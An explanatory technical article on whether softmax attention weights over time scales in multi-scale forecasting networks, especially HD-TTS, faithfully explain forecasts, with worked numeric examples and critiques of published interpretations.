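# Reading attention weights over time scales as an explanation of a forecasting model, and where that reading misleads

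## What scale weights are and what they are said to explain

A multi-scale forecaster is a neural network that predicts a time series from several versions of its past, each at a different resolution. It combines what it computes from each version in a weighted sum. The weights are non-negative and usually add up to one, so they look like shares. People who build and use these models often read the weights as an explanation, taking a large weight on the coarse version of the past to mean that slow changes drive the forecast.

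### Forecasting from a network of sensors

For example, a city might have forty air-quality sensors that each report the concentration of fine particles hourly. The readings follow a daily cycle with peaks at rush hour. They drift upwards over several weeks as the heating season begins, and they have gaps because sensors fail. The task is to predict the next 24 hours of readings at every sensor.

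The *look-back window* is the stretch of past observations that the model receives as input. In this example it is four weeks, or 672 hourly values per sensor. *Horizon* can mean either the number of steps ahead at which a single forecast value lies, so that a value for six hours from now has a horizon of 6, or the whole span of the forecast, here 24 hours. Published set-ups vary. For hourly electricity and road-traffic data, *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* (2019) used the past 168 hours to forecast the next 24. Marisca, Alippi and Bianchi (2024), in *Graph-based Forecasting with Missing Data through Spatiotemporal Downsampling*, used 24 hours to forecast 6 on readings from 437 air-quality stations in China. More than a quarter of those readings are missing.

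A model needs a record of which readings are missing, so it receives a *mask* with a one for each reading that arrived and a zero for each that did not. Many models also receive a graph that links each sensor to its *neighbours*, usually those nearby.

The pattern of missing readings determines what data a model can still use. Marisca and colleagues define three patterns by what the chance of a missing reading depends on. In *point missing*, every reading is equally likely to be missing, regardless of earlier readings or other sensors. The gaps are scattered, so the previous hour's value can usually stand in. In *temporal block missing*, the chance depends on whether the sensor's previous reading was missing. A sensor fails for a while, so its own recent readings are unavailable, but its neighbours may still report. In *spatiotemporal block missing*, the chance also depends on the neighbours.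 A group of sensors fails together, as in a blackout, and the nearest usable readings are further back in time or at more distant sensors. In the team's synthetic test data, faults of 8 to 48 steps on top of 5% random gaps removed about 27% of the readings. When every fault also spread to the neighbours, the loss rose to about 67%, even though faults began half as often.

### Time scales

To represent slow changes compactly, a model *downsamples* the window. It can skip, keeping only every k-th value, or average, replacing each run of k values with its mean. For example, if six consecutive hourly readings are 40, 44, 90, 42, 38 and 40, there is a brief spike in the third hour. Skipping with k = 3 leaves 40 and 42, which omits the spike. Averaging leaves 58 and 40, so the spike raises the first value, but the result doesn't show which hour it came from. In classical signal processing, engineers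 smooth a series before they skip, which makes the two methods more similar.

Each resolution is a *time scale*. *MSMIXER* (Cherif, 2026) uses three: a window of 336 steps at full resolution, the same window averaged in groups of four (84 values), and the same window averaged in groups of 16 (21 values). The model in the running example also has three time scales, with 672 hourly values, 28 daily means and 4 weekly means.

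The names of these scales can mislead because they describe the resolution of the data, not the cycles visible in it. Daily means carry no trace of a strictly repeating daily cycle, because each mean covers one whole cycle; only the hourly values show it. Weekly means show the drift of the heating season but hide the difference between weekdays and weekends.

### From raw scores to weights

From each scale the model computes either a *representation*, which is the vector of numbers in which a layer of the network summarises its input, or a complete forecast. Each scale also has a raw score, which can be any real number. A function called softmax turns the scores e₁, e₂ and e₃ into weights:

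w₁ = exp(e₁) / (exp(e₁) + exp(e₂) + exp(e₃))

and likewise for w₂ and w₃. With invented scores for the three scales of the example, the exponentials add up to 4.974, and dividing each by that sum gives the weights.

| Scale | Raw score | exp(score) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly values | 0.5 | 1.649 | 0.33 |
| Daily means | −0.5 | 0.607 | 0.12 |
| Weekly means | 1.0 | 2.718 | 0.55 |

The model then multiplies each scale's representation or forecast by its weight and adds the results. Marisca and colleagues weight representations and pass the sum to another network, which produces the forecast. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Lost Details*, weight finished forecasts, so the sum is the model's output.

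Softmax never returns a weight of exactly zero. Raising the score of one scale also lowers the weights of all the others. If the score of the daily means rises from −0.5 to 1.0 and nothing else changes, the weight of the weekly means falls from 0.55 to 0.38. The size of a weight also depends partly on the designer's choices, because some models divide all scores by a chosen constant, the temperature, before taking exponentials. With a temperature of 0.5, the scores in the table would give the weekly means a weight of 0.71 instead of 0.55.

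### Four kinds of weight that get the same reading

Some models recompute the weights for each input because the useful scale changes from case to case. When a sensor has sent no data for hours, its last few readings are no help, and when its neighbours have sent none either, older data may be the best available. *FEATHer* (2026) derives the scores from the frequency spectrum of the window, so a jagged week and a smooth one can get different weights, and says this emphasises the most informative scales for each input. Zou and colleagues go further and compute a separate set of weights for every future step, using the downsampled history joined to the scale's own forecast. They describe the softmax as a way "to determine the specific contribution of each scale". Marisca and colleagues' HD-TTS model also recomputes its weights for each input, and they call these weights "a natural interpretability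 tool".

Other models learn weights that stay fixed after training. In Cherif's model, the three scores are parameters that start at zero, so each scale begins with a weight of one third. After training, every window from the same dataset gets the same weights. On four datasets from electricity transformers, the full-resolution branch ended with a weight between 0.36 and 0.39. Cherif takes this as "confirming that fine-grained local patterns carry the most predictive signal", while also noting that the weights stayed close to uniform. A move from 0.33 to 0.36 in a single training run is weak evidence for ranking the scales. *Rethinking Patch Based Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Semantic Structured Partitioning* (2026) learns one fixed set of weights per variable and interprets these sets as "distinct scale preferences for different variables".

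Fixed weights need not be the same for every forecast value. Tan, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *GatedLinear*, add up three learned numbers for each score: one for the variable, one for the horizon step and one for the position in the daily or other cycle. The model looks these up in tables and never consults the readings. A noon forecast can thus get other weights than a midnight forecast, but noon during a smog episode gets the same weights as any other noon at that horizon. (The weights here combine forecasting methods, such as trend continuation and repetition of the last cycles, and not time scales, but Tan and colleagues offer them as interpretable in the same way.)

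Routing weights select some scales and switch off the rest. *Pathformer* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cuts the window into patches, which are runs of consecutive steps that the model treats as units. The patch size sets the scale. For each input, a component called a router scores four patch sizes, applies softmax, keeps the few highest weights and sets the others to zero. If the example model kept its top two weights, the hourly values would keep 0.33, the weekly means would keep 0.55, and the daily means would drop out. The paper's formula does not rescale the remaining weights, so they would add up to 0.88. A zero is more informative than a small softmax weight, because the model ignores that patch size altogether. But the zero applies to only one block of the network. The model stacks three blocks, each with its own router, and another block may use a scale that this one drops.

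The last kind is attention over individual time steps, which assigns a weight to each past hour rather than to each resolution. The model compares a vector for the step it is computing with a vector for each earlier step, turns the matches into weights by softmax, and adds up the earlier steps' *value* vectors in those proportions. In the running example this would give 672 weights, and a reader would look for peaks at 24 or 168 hours back. *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* uses such weights to identify seasonal patterns and lagged effects, but acknowledges that in the standard design they would not indicate importance on their own. That design runs several attention units, or heads, in parallel, each with its own value vectors, and a weight's meaning depends on the vector it multiplies. To make the weights readable, the paper has all heads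 share one set of value vectors.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

Research on language models calls an explanation *plausible* if it convinces people and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that authors often conflate the two and that either can occur without the other. They imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text whenever its answer is right, and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would come to trust the sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, even though the highlights would have no connection with how the system reached any answer.

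Readers can also confuse plausibility with faithfulness when they interpret scale weights. An air-quality expert who sees a weight of 0.55 on the weekly means in November may find it plausible, since the heating season is a slow process. That judgement draws on what the expert already believes about the air and is not evidence about the network. Conversely, a weight that looks absurd may be faithful if the model relies on something absurd. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness, and that a model's "inherent interpretability" is a claim that needs to be verified like any other. They also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies and will fail on some inputs.

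*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, which makes verification hard. Researchers instead use stand-in measures, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

### Four claims in one sentence

"The model attends to the weekly scale" can mean any of the following:

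1. The model multiplied the weekly representation by 0.55.
2. The weekly scale contributed most to the forecast value. More of the number that came out passed through that scale than through any other.
3. The forecast depends on the weekly scale's information. Remove or alter that information, and the forecast changes a good deal.
4. Slow dynamics drive the pollution itself.

Claim 1 is true by construction, because anyone can read the number from the computation. Claims 2 and 3 are also about the model, but each could be false while claim 1 is true. Claim 4 is about the air over the city, and we would learn little about that from even a perfectly faithful account of a poor model.

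One of Cherif's experiments shows how much claims 1 and 3 can diverge. On an hourly dataset, the two coarser branches together received 0.64 of the weight. A version trained without them had a mean squared error of 0.414, against 0.417 for the full model, which is effectively a tie for a single run. The forecaster could therefore do without the branches that received most of the weight. But the comparison does not settle what the full model relied on, because a retrained model can learn to compensate for missing branches.

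Published work moves easily from one claim to the next. *Dual-Scale Temporal Fusion Reveals Structured Predictability in Subseasonal-to-Seasonal Temperature Prediction* (Bashir, Wang and Yan, 2026) forecasts temperatures over the continental United States 30 to 90 days ahead. One branch of the model uses the same calendar day in earlier years, the other uses recent weather, and a weight called λ, computed for every point on the map, balances the two (claim 1). The paper then describes λ as setting the "relative contribution" of the branches (claim 2) and says that larger values mean "greater reliance on historical climate context" (claim 3). In winter λ is higher over the north and the mountains, and the title presents the whole pattern as revealing something about predictability (claim 4).

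The evidence supports part of this. The combined model had lower errors than versions with only one branch, so both sources are useful overall. But this does not establish that the map of λ shows where the model relies on each source. Bashir and colleagues call the winter pattern "physically plausible", which it is, but a plausible pattern may not faithfully reflect how the model makes its forecasts. They also caution that λ is a learned gating variable rather than a physical quantity, and that its association with forecast error is not a causal mechanism.

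Claim 2 follows from claim 1 only if the quantities being weighted are of similar size and do not cancel out, and if whatever follows the weighted sum does not change their shares. In the temperature model, a further network corrects the fused forecast, so the last condition needs checking.

Claim 3 also requires that what the model stores under the label "weekly" come only from the weekly means, not from the other scales. In addition, the weights must be nearly the only ones that would have produced this forecast. If quite different weights would have done equally well, the model's actual weights explain little. Natural language processing researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether attention weights meet this second condition.

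Interpreting changes in the weights requires further assumptions. For example, the weight may shift towards the weekly means for hours that lie farther ahead. Attributing this shift to slow dynamics requires ruling out that the hourly branch simply forecasts badly at that range, or that training produced the shift for some other reason. Similarly, when a sensor stops reporting, the weight may shift towards representations that pool data from its neighbours. Concluding that the forecast now relies on those neighbours assumes that losing their readings, rather than something else in the same representations, would make the forecast worse.

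## How one forecaster computes and reads its scale weights

Marisca and colleagues draw both of these conclusions about their own model, HD-TTS (Hierarchical Downsampling Time-Then-Space). Their 2024 paper is the clearest published example of reading scale weights as an explanation. It gives the formula for the weights and plots them for each sensor at a near and a distant forecast step. The plots use synthetic data generated by a known process, and an appendix adds a control experiment.

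### From readings to sixteen representations

HD-TTS processes each sensor's history separately before exchanging information between sensors. First, a small network called the input encoder produces a vector of 64 numbers for each sensor at each time step. Its inputs are the reading, the mask, time features such as the time of day, and a vector of 32 learned numbers specific to the sensor. The model replaces a missing reading with the last observed value, so a sensor that failed ten hours ago contributes the same value ten times, and only the mask distinguishes the copies from real readings.

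The next stage alternates recurrent layers with downsampling. A recurrent layer goes through a sequence one step at a time and updates a memory as it goes, so its last vector can reflect everything that came before. HD-TTS then keeps every third vector and passes the shortened sequence to the next layer. The main experiments use four layers. For a look-back window of 72 steps, the sequences shrink like this:

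| Layer | Vectors received | Steps between them | Vectors passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 1 | 24 |
| 2 | 24 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 9 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 1 |

The last vector from each layer becomes the sensor's representation at that time scale. The coarser layers therefore work on vectors that the finer layers have computed, rather than on sparse raw readings. For air quality and weather, the team used windows of only 24 steps, so by the same calculation the fourth layer receives a single vector. That layer still counts as the slowest of the four time scales, although it has no sequence to process.

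The spatial stage runs separately for each time scale and is the first stage in which sensors receive information from their neighbours. In a step called *message passing*, every sensor receives vectors computed from its neighbours' representations and adds their sum to its own representation. The model then *pools* the sensors into groups, merging the vectors of each group into one. It repeats the process by passing messages between neighbouring groups and pooling again, for three rounds in the main experiments. An algorithm forms the groups by picking centres spaced roughly evenly over the graph and assigning each remaining sensor to one of them. It uses only the graph, so the groups are the same for every input.

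The task needs forecasts for individual sensors, so the model has to undo the grouping. It *lifts* each group's vector by copying it to all the members, mixes the copies along the links of the graph, and repeats this until it reaches the original sensors.

With L time scales and K rounds of pooling, each sensor has L(K + 1) representations. The "+ 1" is for spatial level 0, which skips the spatial stage and contains only the sensor's own history. For example, four time scales and three rounds of pooling give 16 representations per sensor.

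### One softmax for time and space

To score a representation z, HD-TTS multiplies it number by number with a learned vector θ and adds up the products. Softmax then turns all of a sensor's scores into weights. For time scale l and spatial level k:

e(l,k) = z(l,k) · θ

w(l,k) = exp(e(l,k)) / Σ exp(e(l′,k′))

The denominator sums over every combination of time scale and spatial level. The weighted sum of the representations, again a vector of 64 numbers, goes to a final network with two hidden layers.

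The same θ scores every scale at every sensor, and the mask has no direct role in the scoring. If a sensor's recent readings are missing, the gap affects the weight of its fine scale only if it is reflected in the representation and training has shaped θ to pick it up. Marisca and colleagues correctly describe the weights as conditioned on the observations and on the pattern of missing data, but all of that conditioning goes through the representations.

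Time and space share one softmax, so each weight belongs to a pair of one time scale and one spatial level. The weights below are invented examples for one sensor in a model with three time scales and three spatial levels.

| | Own history (level 0) | Small groups (level 1) | Large groups (level 2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Middle | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
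| Coarse | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Total | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 1.00 |

The weight of the fine time scale is 0.42 if the reader counts the spatial levels and 0.30 otherwise. An even split over the nine representations would give each 0.11, so none of the six that involve neighbours stands out, but together they hold 0.52, more than the sensor's own history. Readers could therefore explain the same forecast differently depending on whether they look for the brightest cell in a plot or add up the columns.

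In the basic version of HD-TTS, a sensor has one set of weights per window, and the final network computes all the future values from the same weighted sum, so the weights can't be used to compare near and distant future steps. The team therefore also describes a *multi-step decoder*, which computes a separate set of weights, and so a separate weighted sum, for every future step. With nine representations and 36 future steps, each sensor has 324 weights per window. The team used this variant for the real-world datasets and for the weight plots.

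As the variant's formula stands, a single final network produces the forecasts for all future steps, and its only input is the weighted sum of the representations. The representations are the same for every step, so the forecasts can differ between steps only if the weights do, whatever the data look like.

### The synthetic data

For the plots, Marisca and colleagues used their own dataset, GraphMSO (Graph Multiple Superimposed Oscillators). Each of N sensors starts with its own sine wave, sin(t / e^(i/N)) for sensor number i. The benchmark version has 100 sensors, with periods ranging from about 6 to 17 steps. The ratios between the periods are irrational, so a sum of several waves never repeats exactly.

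The model's input series are such sums. In the benchmark version, a random graph gives each sensor three incoming links, and each sensor's series is its own wave plus the waves of five others, drawn at random from those within a few links of it. A sensor's future is therefore hard to predict from its own past alone. A model that compares sensors can, in principle, recover the individual waves, which are each easy to predict. Accordingly, under spatiotemporal block gaps, a recurrent network without access to neighbours had a mean absolute error of 1.137, while the best models with access had errors of 0.65 to 0.70.

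The plots come from a simpler set-up. The team arranged the sensors in a line, so that neighbours in the graph are also neighbours in the figure, and added to each sensor's wave only the waves of the sensors directly beside it. A sensor in the middle of the line carries three waves instead of six. When one sensor fails for a stretch of time, the sensors on either side fail with it. The data also contain scattered single gaps. The plotted model has three time scales and three spatial levels, so it has nine representations per sensor, compared with 16 in the benchmark model.

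These simplifications make the figure legible, but the model in the plots isn't the one whose accuracy the paper reports. The graph, the signals and the number of scales are all different.

### What the authors see in the weights

The figure shows the mask for one window next to the weights of every sensor, for the first and last forecast steps. Marisca and colleagues point out several patterns.

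For the first step, the model concentrates its weight on the finest time scale when a sensor's most recent readings are present, and puts more weight on the higher spatial levels when they are missing. The team concludes that "the information is retrieved from the corresponding temporal scale" of the sensor's neighbours.

The coarser time scales get more weight for the last step. The team expected this, explaining that representations of slower dynamics "become more relevant when forecasting values farther in time". That expectation is odd for these data. If the waves in the plotted version have the same range of periods as in the benchmark, none takes longer than about 17 steps to repeat. Adding two waves of nearly equal period produces a slow rise and fall in amplitude, but the series otherwise contain no slow process for a coarse scale to capture. The shift may therefore need another explanation,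 even if it is real.

The weights also vary between sensors with the same or similar gaps. Marisca and colleagues attribute this to the sensors' different signals, which seems reasonable, though the encoder's sensor-specific vectors could have the same effect. This variation complicates their account of missing data, because if signals and gaps both influence the weights, a reader can't tell from one plot which produced a given difference.

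In a control experiment described in the appendix, the team gave every sensor the same time series but kept the pattern of gaps. Differences between sensors could then come from the gaps, a sensor's position on the line, or its learned vector, but not from the signal. In both the original data and the control, a representation received less weight when missing data affected its scale at that sensor. The contrast between high and low weights was sharper in the control.

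This is decent evidence that gaps change the weights, and few papers that interpret such weights test them even this much. But making the signals identical also changes the forecasting problem, because any working neighbour now supplies exactly the value that a failed sensor would have reported. Borrowing from neighbours should therefore work better than it does in the original data. It is also unclear from the description whether the team trained a new model for the control or fed the new series to the old one. If they trained a new model, the sharper contrast could reflect what it learned from identical signals, as well as the removal of distracting differences between signals from the plot.

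### How far the evidence goes

The control concerns what influences the weights, but the weights explain a forecast only if they also influence it in the way the reading assumes. The paper doesn't test this. The reading is based on inspecting plotted examples. The team didn't alter any weights to see whether the forecast changed, remove a scale from the trained model, or hide the neighbours' readings at a failed sensor. They report no averages over many windows, so it's hard to know how typical the plotted ones are. They also report no comparison between models trained from different random starting points.

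The plots therefore establish that the model multiplied certain representations by certain weights, which is the first of the four claims that "the model attends to the weekly scale" can express. They also show that these weights vary with the gaps and with the forecast step.

The weights don't support the claim about contribution, because they show neither the size of the weighted vectors nor what the final network does with their sum. The statement that information "is retrieved" from neighbours is a claim about dependence. It is quite likely true of GraphMSO, given how badly the model without neighbours performed, but that evidence comes from another model's error, not from the weights. The formula for GraphMSO already specifies what drives the series, so the claim about the process behind the data doesn't rest on the weights either.

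Interpretation is a small part of Marisca and colleagues' paper, which is about forecasting with missing data, and they present the weights as a tool for inspecting the model. But a user of the model would be most likely to repeat their stronger phrases, such as "retrieved" and "more relevant".

### Why the accuracy results don't settle it

The paper's main evidence is about accuracy, and it includes a comparison that may look like a test of the weights. HD-TTS comes in two variants. In the *isotropic* one, the message from one sensor to another depends on the sender's representation and the strength of the link. In the *anisotropic* one, it also depends on the receiver's representation. Each variant has a counterpart that uses the same kind of message passing but has no hierarchy of scales. These are the mean absolute errors on the benchmark version of GraphMSO:

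| Gaps | Isotropic, no hierarchy | Isotropic HD-TTS | Anisotropic, no hierarchy | Anisotropic HD-TTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point (5%) | 0.113 | 0.058 | 0.096 | 0.062 |
| Temporal block | 0.271 | 0.247 | 0.251 | 0.261 |
| Spatiotemporal block | 0.697 | 0.651 | 0.669 | 0.679 |

Under spatiotemporal block gaps, the setting closest to that of the weight plots, the hierarchy reduced the isotropic variant's error by about 7%, from 0.697 to 0.651. The anisotropic variant's error was slightly higher with the hierarchy (0.679) than without it (0.669), a difference within the spread between runs. The claim that HD-TTS beats all the baselines on GraphMSO holds for the better of its two variants in each row.

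The largest gains are in the first row, where only one reading in twenty is missing. If the hierarchy helped mainly by letting the model shift weight away from gaps, we would expect the gains to grow as more readings go missing. Marisca and colleagues note this and suggest that separate representations for different scales may be useful even when missing information is easy to recover.

On real data, the hierarchy's effect depends on the dataset. For weather at 487 points in England, again with spatiotemporal block gaps, the hierarchy lowered the error of both variants, from 5.08 to 4.64 and from 4.81 to 4.65. For road traffic in Los Angeles, it raised the isotropic variant's error slightly, from 3.36 to 3.40. The team's explanation is that the graph represents the road network poorly, so pooling groups sensors that are far apart by road.

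These comparisons test the hierarchy as a whole. The counterpart models, which were trained separately, lack the coarse layers, the pooling and the scale weights, so when HD-TTS has the lower error, any of these parts could be the reason. A version that averaged the 16 representations would show whether the adaptive weights add anything, but the paper doesn't include one. Even if the adaptive weights do lower the average error, a user still wouldn't know what a weight of 0.30 means for one sensor on one afternoon.

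The anisotropic variant shows the difference between the two questions. Its hierarchy did not help under spatiotemporal block gaps, but it also computes 16 weights per sensor that sum to one, and someone could plot and describe them in the same words. The same is true of the Los Angeles model, where a high weight on a coarse spatial level would refer to groups that the team itself considers badly formed.

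### Follow-up work in 2025 and 2026

Later papers have reused the data, missing-data patterns and hierarchical design of HD-TTS, but none of those described here tests whether its weights can be read as an explanation. Bilal and Carretero López (2025), in *Temporal Graph MLP Mixer for Spatio-Temporal Forecasting*, reuse GraphMSO and the same three patterns of gaps. They describe the attention in HD-TTS as "enabling the model to focus selectively on relevant features across scales", treating this as a known property of the design without examining the weights. Their own model has an error of 1.192 under spatiotemporal block gaps, much higher than the 0.651 of HD-TTS, so their experiments give no reason to doubt the older model's accuracy.

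Papers on other designs also use this vocabulary. *ST-Hyper* (2025), a forecaster with several temporal and spatial scales, uses normalised weights "to decide the contribution of features at each temporal scale". Zou and colleagues say that their mechanism selects the most reliable scale for each future step. Reliability differs from contribution or dependence. A scale could be the most accurate for a given step, yet removing it would hardly change the combined forecast if another scale predicts nearly the same value.

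*Over-squashing in Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks* (Marisca, Bamberger and colleagues, 2025), which has the same first author as the earlier HD-TTS paper, studies the flow of information in related models more directly. It examines how much a small change in one sensor's input at one past step can alter the model's final representation. In models that use convolutions over time, where each layer combines a few adjacent steps, it finds that stacking these layers favours the distant past over the recent past.

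Counting paths shows why. With ten layers that each combine two adjacent steps, the latest reading can reach the output by only one path, the reading before it by 10, and the one before that by 45. In one of the team's tests, standard networks with more than five layers failed to learn to copy the last of 16 values, which looks like a very easy task for a forecaster. The analysis doesn't cover recurrent layers, which HD-TTS uses, so the result can't be applied to it. But the method measures a form of dependence without using attention weights, and its result went against the common assumption that such models favour recent data.

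Two papers from October 2026, each with a co-author of HD-TTS, study other parts of the design. In *When Missingness Follows the Graph*, Chialà, Ferrini and colleagues (2026) study faults that spread between connected sensors. They prove that when a method fills a gap by passing values along the links, the filled-in values carry no more independent pieces of information than there are working sensors on the edge of the gap. On a line of sensors like the one in the weight plots, that means two at most, however many sensors have failed. The result shows how little information may be available from neighbours during a regional blackout, though the limit doesn't apply directly to HD-TTS, which doesn't fill gaps this way and can also draw on older data.

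In *Learning to Forecast on Multiple Spatiotemporal Hierarchies*, Moretti, Alippi and Cini (2026) test what a hierarchy contributes by varying how the sensors are grouped. A model trained on many groupings had lower errors on all four datasets than models trained on a single grouping. On the English weather data, groups formed from the graph gave a lower error than random groups (39.2 against 40.2). On Los Angeles traffic, the two did about equally well (3.003 for graph-based groups and 2.997 for random ones). Moretti and colleagues caution that the two kinds of grouping also differ in the number and size of the groups. Still, the traffic result suggests that a coarse spatial level can help a forecaster without corresponding to any real region. A large weight on such a level would not be evidence of regional dynamics.

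## Whether a large weight means a large contribution

The plots of HD-TTS don't show whether the scale with the largest weight supplies most of the forecast. For some models, a reader can work out how much each scale supplies and compare that with the scale's weight.

### The exact split in a linear model

Suppose a model adds up three weighted representations z₁, z₂ and z₃, and a linear output layer turns the sum into a forecast ŷ. A linear layer multiplies each number in the vector by a learned coefficient, adds the products, and then adds a constant b. If a stands for the list of coefficients, then

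ŷ = a · (w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃) + b = w₁(a · z₁) + w₂(a · z₂) + w₃(a · z₃) + b

The number a · z₁ is what the output layer would return, apart from the constant, if it received only the first scale at full weight. It is that scale's *readout*, r₁. The contribution of scale s is its weight times its own readout:

c(s) = w(s) × r(s)

The contributions and the constant add up exactly to the forecast. In models that weight finished forecasts, each scale's forecast is already its readout.

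For example, a model with b = 0 might forecast how far a particle reading will be above the average of its look-back window.

| Scale | Weight | Readout | Contribution | Share of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly values | 0.2 | 10 | 2.0 | 65% |
| Daily means | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | 19% |
| Weekly means | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 16% |
| Total | 1.0 | | 3.1 | 100% |

The weekly means have half the attention weight but supply about 16% of the forecast. The hourly values have the smallest weight and supply almost two thirds. A scale's share of the forecast is its weight multiplied by r(s)/ŷ, so the share and the weight are equal only if the scale's readout equals the combined forecast. The weekly readout is about a third of the forecast, so the weekly share is about a third of the weekly weight.

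These shares also depend on where zero is set. Suppose the window average is 40, and we state the readouts as full concentrations of 50, 42 and 41. The forecast is then 43.1, which is the same prediction as before, but the contributions are now 10, 12.6 and 20.5. Their shares are 23%, 29% and 48%, close to the weights. Adding 40 to every readout raises each scale's contribution by 40 times its weight, and because the weights sum to one, the forecast rises by 40.

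Whether the scales should be credited with the 40 depends on where it comes from. Many forecasters subtract the window's mean before the first layer and add it back after the last, a step called reversible instance normalisation. In such a model none of the scales produced the 40, so it makes more sense to measure contributions relative to the window mean. The same question arises for the constant b, but it matters less.

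Contributions can also cancel. If the weights are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 and the readouts are 20, −20 and 3, the contributions are 9, −9 and 0.3, and the forecast is 0.3. The signed shares are 3,000%, −3,000% and 100%. If we ignore the signs, the shares are 49%, 49% and 2%. A single percentage per scale cannot show both that deleting the first two contributions together would leave the forecast unchanged and that deleting just one of them would move it by 9.

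### No unique split after a nonlinear network

HD-TTS passes its weighted sum to a network with two hidden layers, so the derivation above doesn't apply. For example, suppose the hourly scale adds 2 to the input of a hidden unit and the weekly scale adds 3. The unit subtracts 4 from the total and returns the result, or zero if the result is negative. It returns 1 with both scales present and 0 with either one missing.

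If we measure each scale's contribution by how much the output drops when we remove it, both scales get credit for the full 1, which makes 2 in total for an output of 1. If we add the scales one at a time, whichever comes second gets all the credit. Averaging over the two orders gives each scale a half. This is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. It is a sensible convention, but another rule could divide the same output differently.

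Engineers face a related problem when they shrink mixture-of-experts language models. A layer in these models adds up the outputs of several subnetworks, or experts, each multiplied by a gate weight. *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (2026) describes three scores for choosing which experts to delete, none of which relies on the gate weight alone. One multiplies the gate weight by the size of the expert's output, and the other two use the size of the output without the gate weight. The paper criticizes all three for scoring each expert separately, which ignores interactions between experts.

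The vector that enters the output network is a sum, so we can still split it exactly into the contributions of its terms. This exact split does not extend to HD-TTS's forecast, which the output network computes from that vector.

### Fixed weights with changing contributions

The M2Patch forecaster, from *Structured Latent Space Modeling over Multi-Scale Temporal Patches* (Chen, Yi and Yiu, 2026), cuts the look-back window into overlapping patches of two or three different lengths. Each length has its own network and linear output layer, which produces a complete forecast. The model adds these forecasts using softmax weights that stay fixed after training. Because the result is a weighted sum, it can be split exactly into one contribution per patch length.

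The team also measured what each scale supplied at every future step t, which few papers on scale weights do. Their "effective contribution" is

|w(s) × ŷ(s,t)| / Σ |w(s′) × ŷ(s′,t)|

where ŷ(s,t) is the forecast from scale s for step t, and the sum runs over all scales. The paper uses the symbol w here, which in its fusion formula stands for the raw scores before softmax. The formula makes sense only with the normalised weights, since a raw score can be zero or negative for a scale that the model uses.

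In four examples from a dataset of electricity-transformer readings, the contributions changed along the horizon. The fine scale contributed more at first, and the coarse scale contributed more where a trend dominated. For oil temperature, the larger contribution alternated between the two scales. Since the weights were constant, only the readouts caused these changes. For instance, with fixed weights of 0.4 (fine) and 0.6 (coarse), readouts of 5 and 2 give the fine scale 63% of the total. If the readouts at a later step are 1 and 3, the fine scale's share drops to 18%.

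M2Patch is therefore a clear counterexample to reading the weight as a share of the forecast. Because the formula uses absolute values, a scale that lowers the forecast gets the same credit as one that raises it, so the formula can't show when two scales cancel each other.

The measured contributions also depend on the zero point. M2Patch combines the scales before it undoes the normalisation, so zero at that stage represents the window mean. A fine-scale forecast that oscillates around the mean crosses zero twice in every cycle. At those steps its measured contribution falls to zero and the coarse scale has the larger share, even though the model still uses the two scales in the same way. This could explain some of the alternation for oil temperature. If the team instead computed the shares after restoring the mean, large means would pull the shares towards the fixed weights.

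Chen and colleagues conclude that the output stage "recruits the most informative granularity at every prediction step". Their measurement does not establish this, because an output stage with fixed weights makes no new selection at each step, and a granularity that contributes a lot is not necessarily informative.

In their accuracy results on a weather dataset, the versions with three scales and with one scale had practically the same mean squared error (0.252 and 0.251). On a small dataset of illness counts, the three-scale version did much better (1.345 against 1.654). The softmax weights sum to one in both three-scale models, whether or not the extra scales improve the forecast.

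### A path that the weights do not cover

MSMIXER, Cherif's model with three fixed weights, also lets each branch produce a complete forecast. Averaged over four datasets, the weights are 0.37 for full resolution, 0.33 for averages over four steps and 0.31 for averages over 16. This ranking doesn't support Cherif's interpretation that fine patterns carry the most signal, because each branch has its own output layer and nothing in the design keeps the three outputs at a similar size. The branches' contributions could be in a quite different order from their weights.

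There is a further problem, because the three branches produce only part of the forecast. A parallel path splits the full window into a moving average and the remainder, and maps each to the forecast with a linear layer. The model then blends the two parts:

forecast = α × (weighted sum of the branches) + (1 − α) × (linear path)

The blending weight α is another learned number between zero and one. It was 0.49 for 96-step forecasts on the hourly dataset ETTh1. Multiplying α by the scale weights gives each path's coefficient in the final forecast.

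| Path | Scale weight | Multiplier in the forecast (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Full resolution | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Averages over 4 steps | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Averages over 16 steps | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Linear path | none | 0.51 |

The path with the largest multiplier has no scale weight. It takes every value in the window as input and extracts a trend from them, so it can supply both fine and slow patterns. Even an accurate ranking of the three branches would leave out whatever this path contributes.

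Cherif takes α values near 0.5 as confirmation that the two parts contribute about equally. The same objection applies, since equal multipliers give equal contributions only if the two outputs are of similar size. Also, α starts training at 0.5, just as each scale weight starts at one third. It ended between 0.49 and 0.53 in 15 of the 16 combinations of dataset and horizon, and reached 0.59 in the other. These values could equally well mean that the two parts contribute equally or that the loss depended too little on α for training to move it far.

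The near-tie between the full model and the version without its two coarser branches comes from a set of ablations on ETTh1 with a horizon of 96. Together, they allow a fuller comparison of the attention weights with the effect of removing parts of the model.

| Version | Scale weight of the removed branches | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | – | 0.417 |
| Without averages over 16 steps | 0.32 | 0.414 |
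| Without either averaged branch | 0.64 | 0.414 |
| Without all three branches | 1.00 | 0.422 |
| Without the linear path | – | 0.421 |

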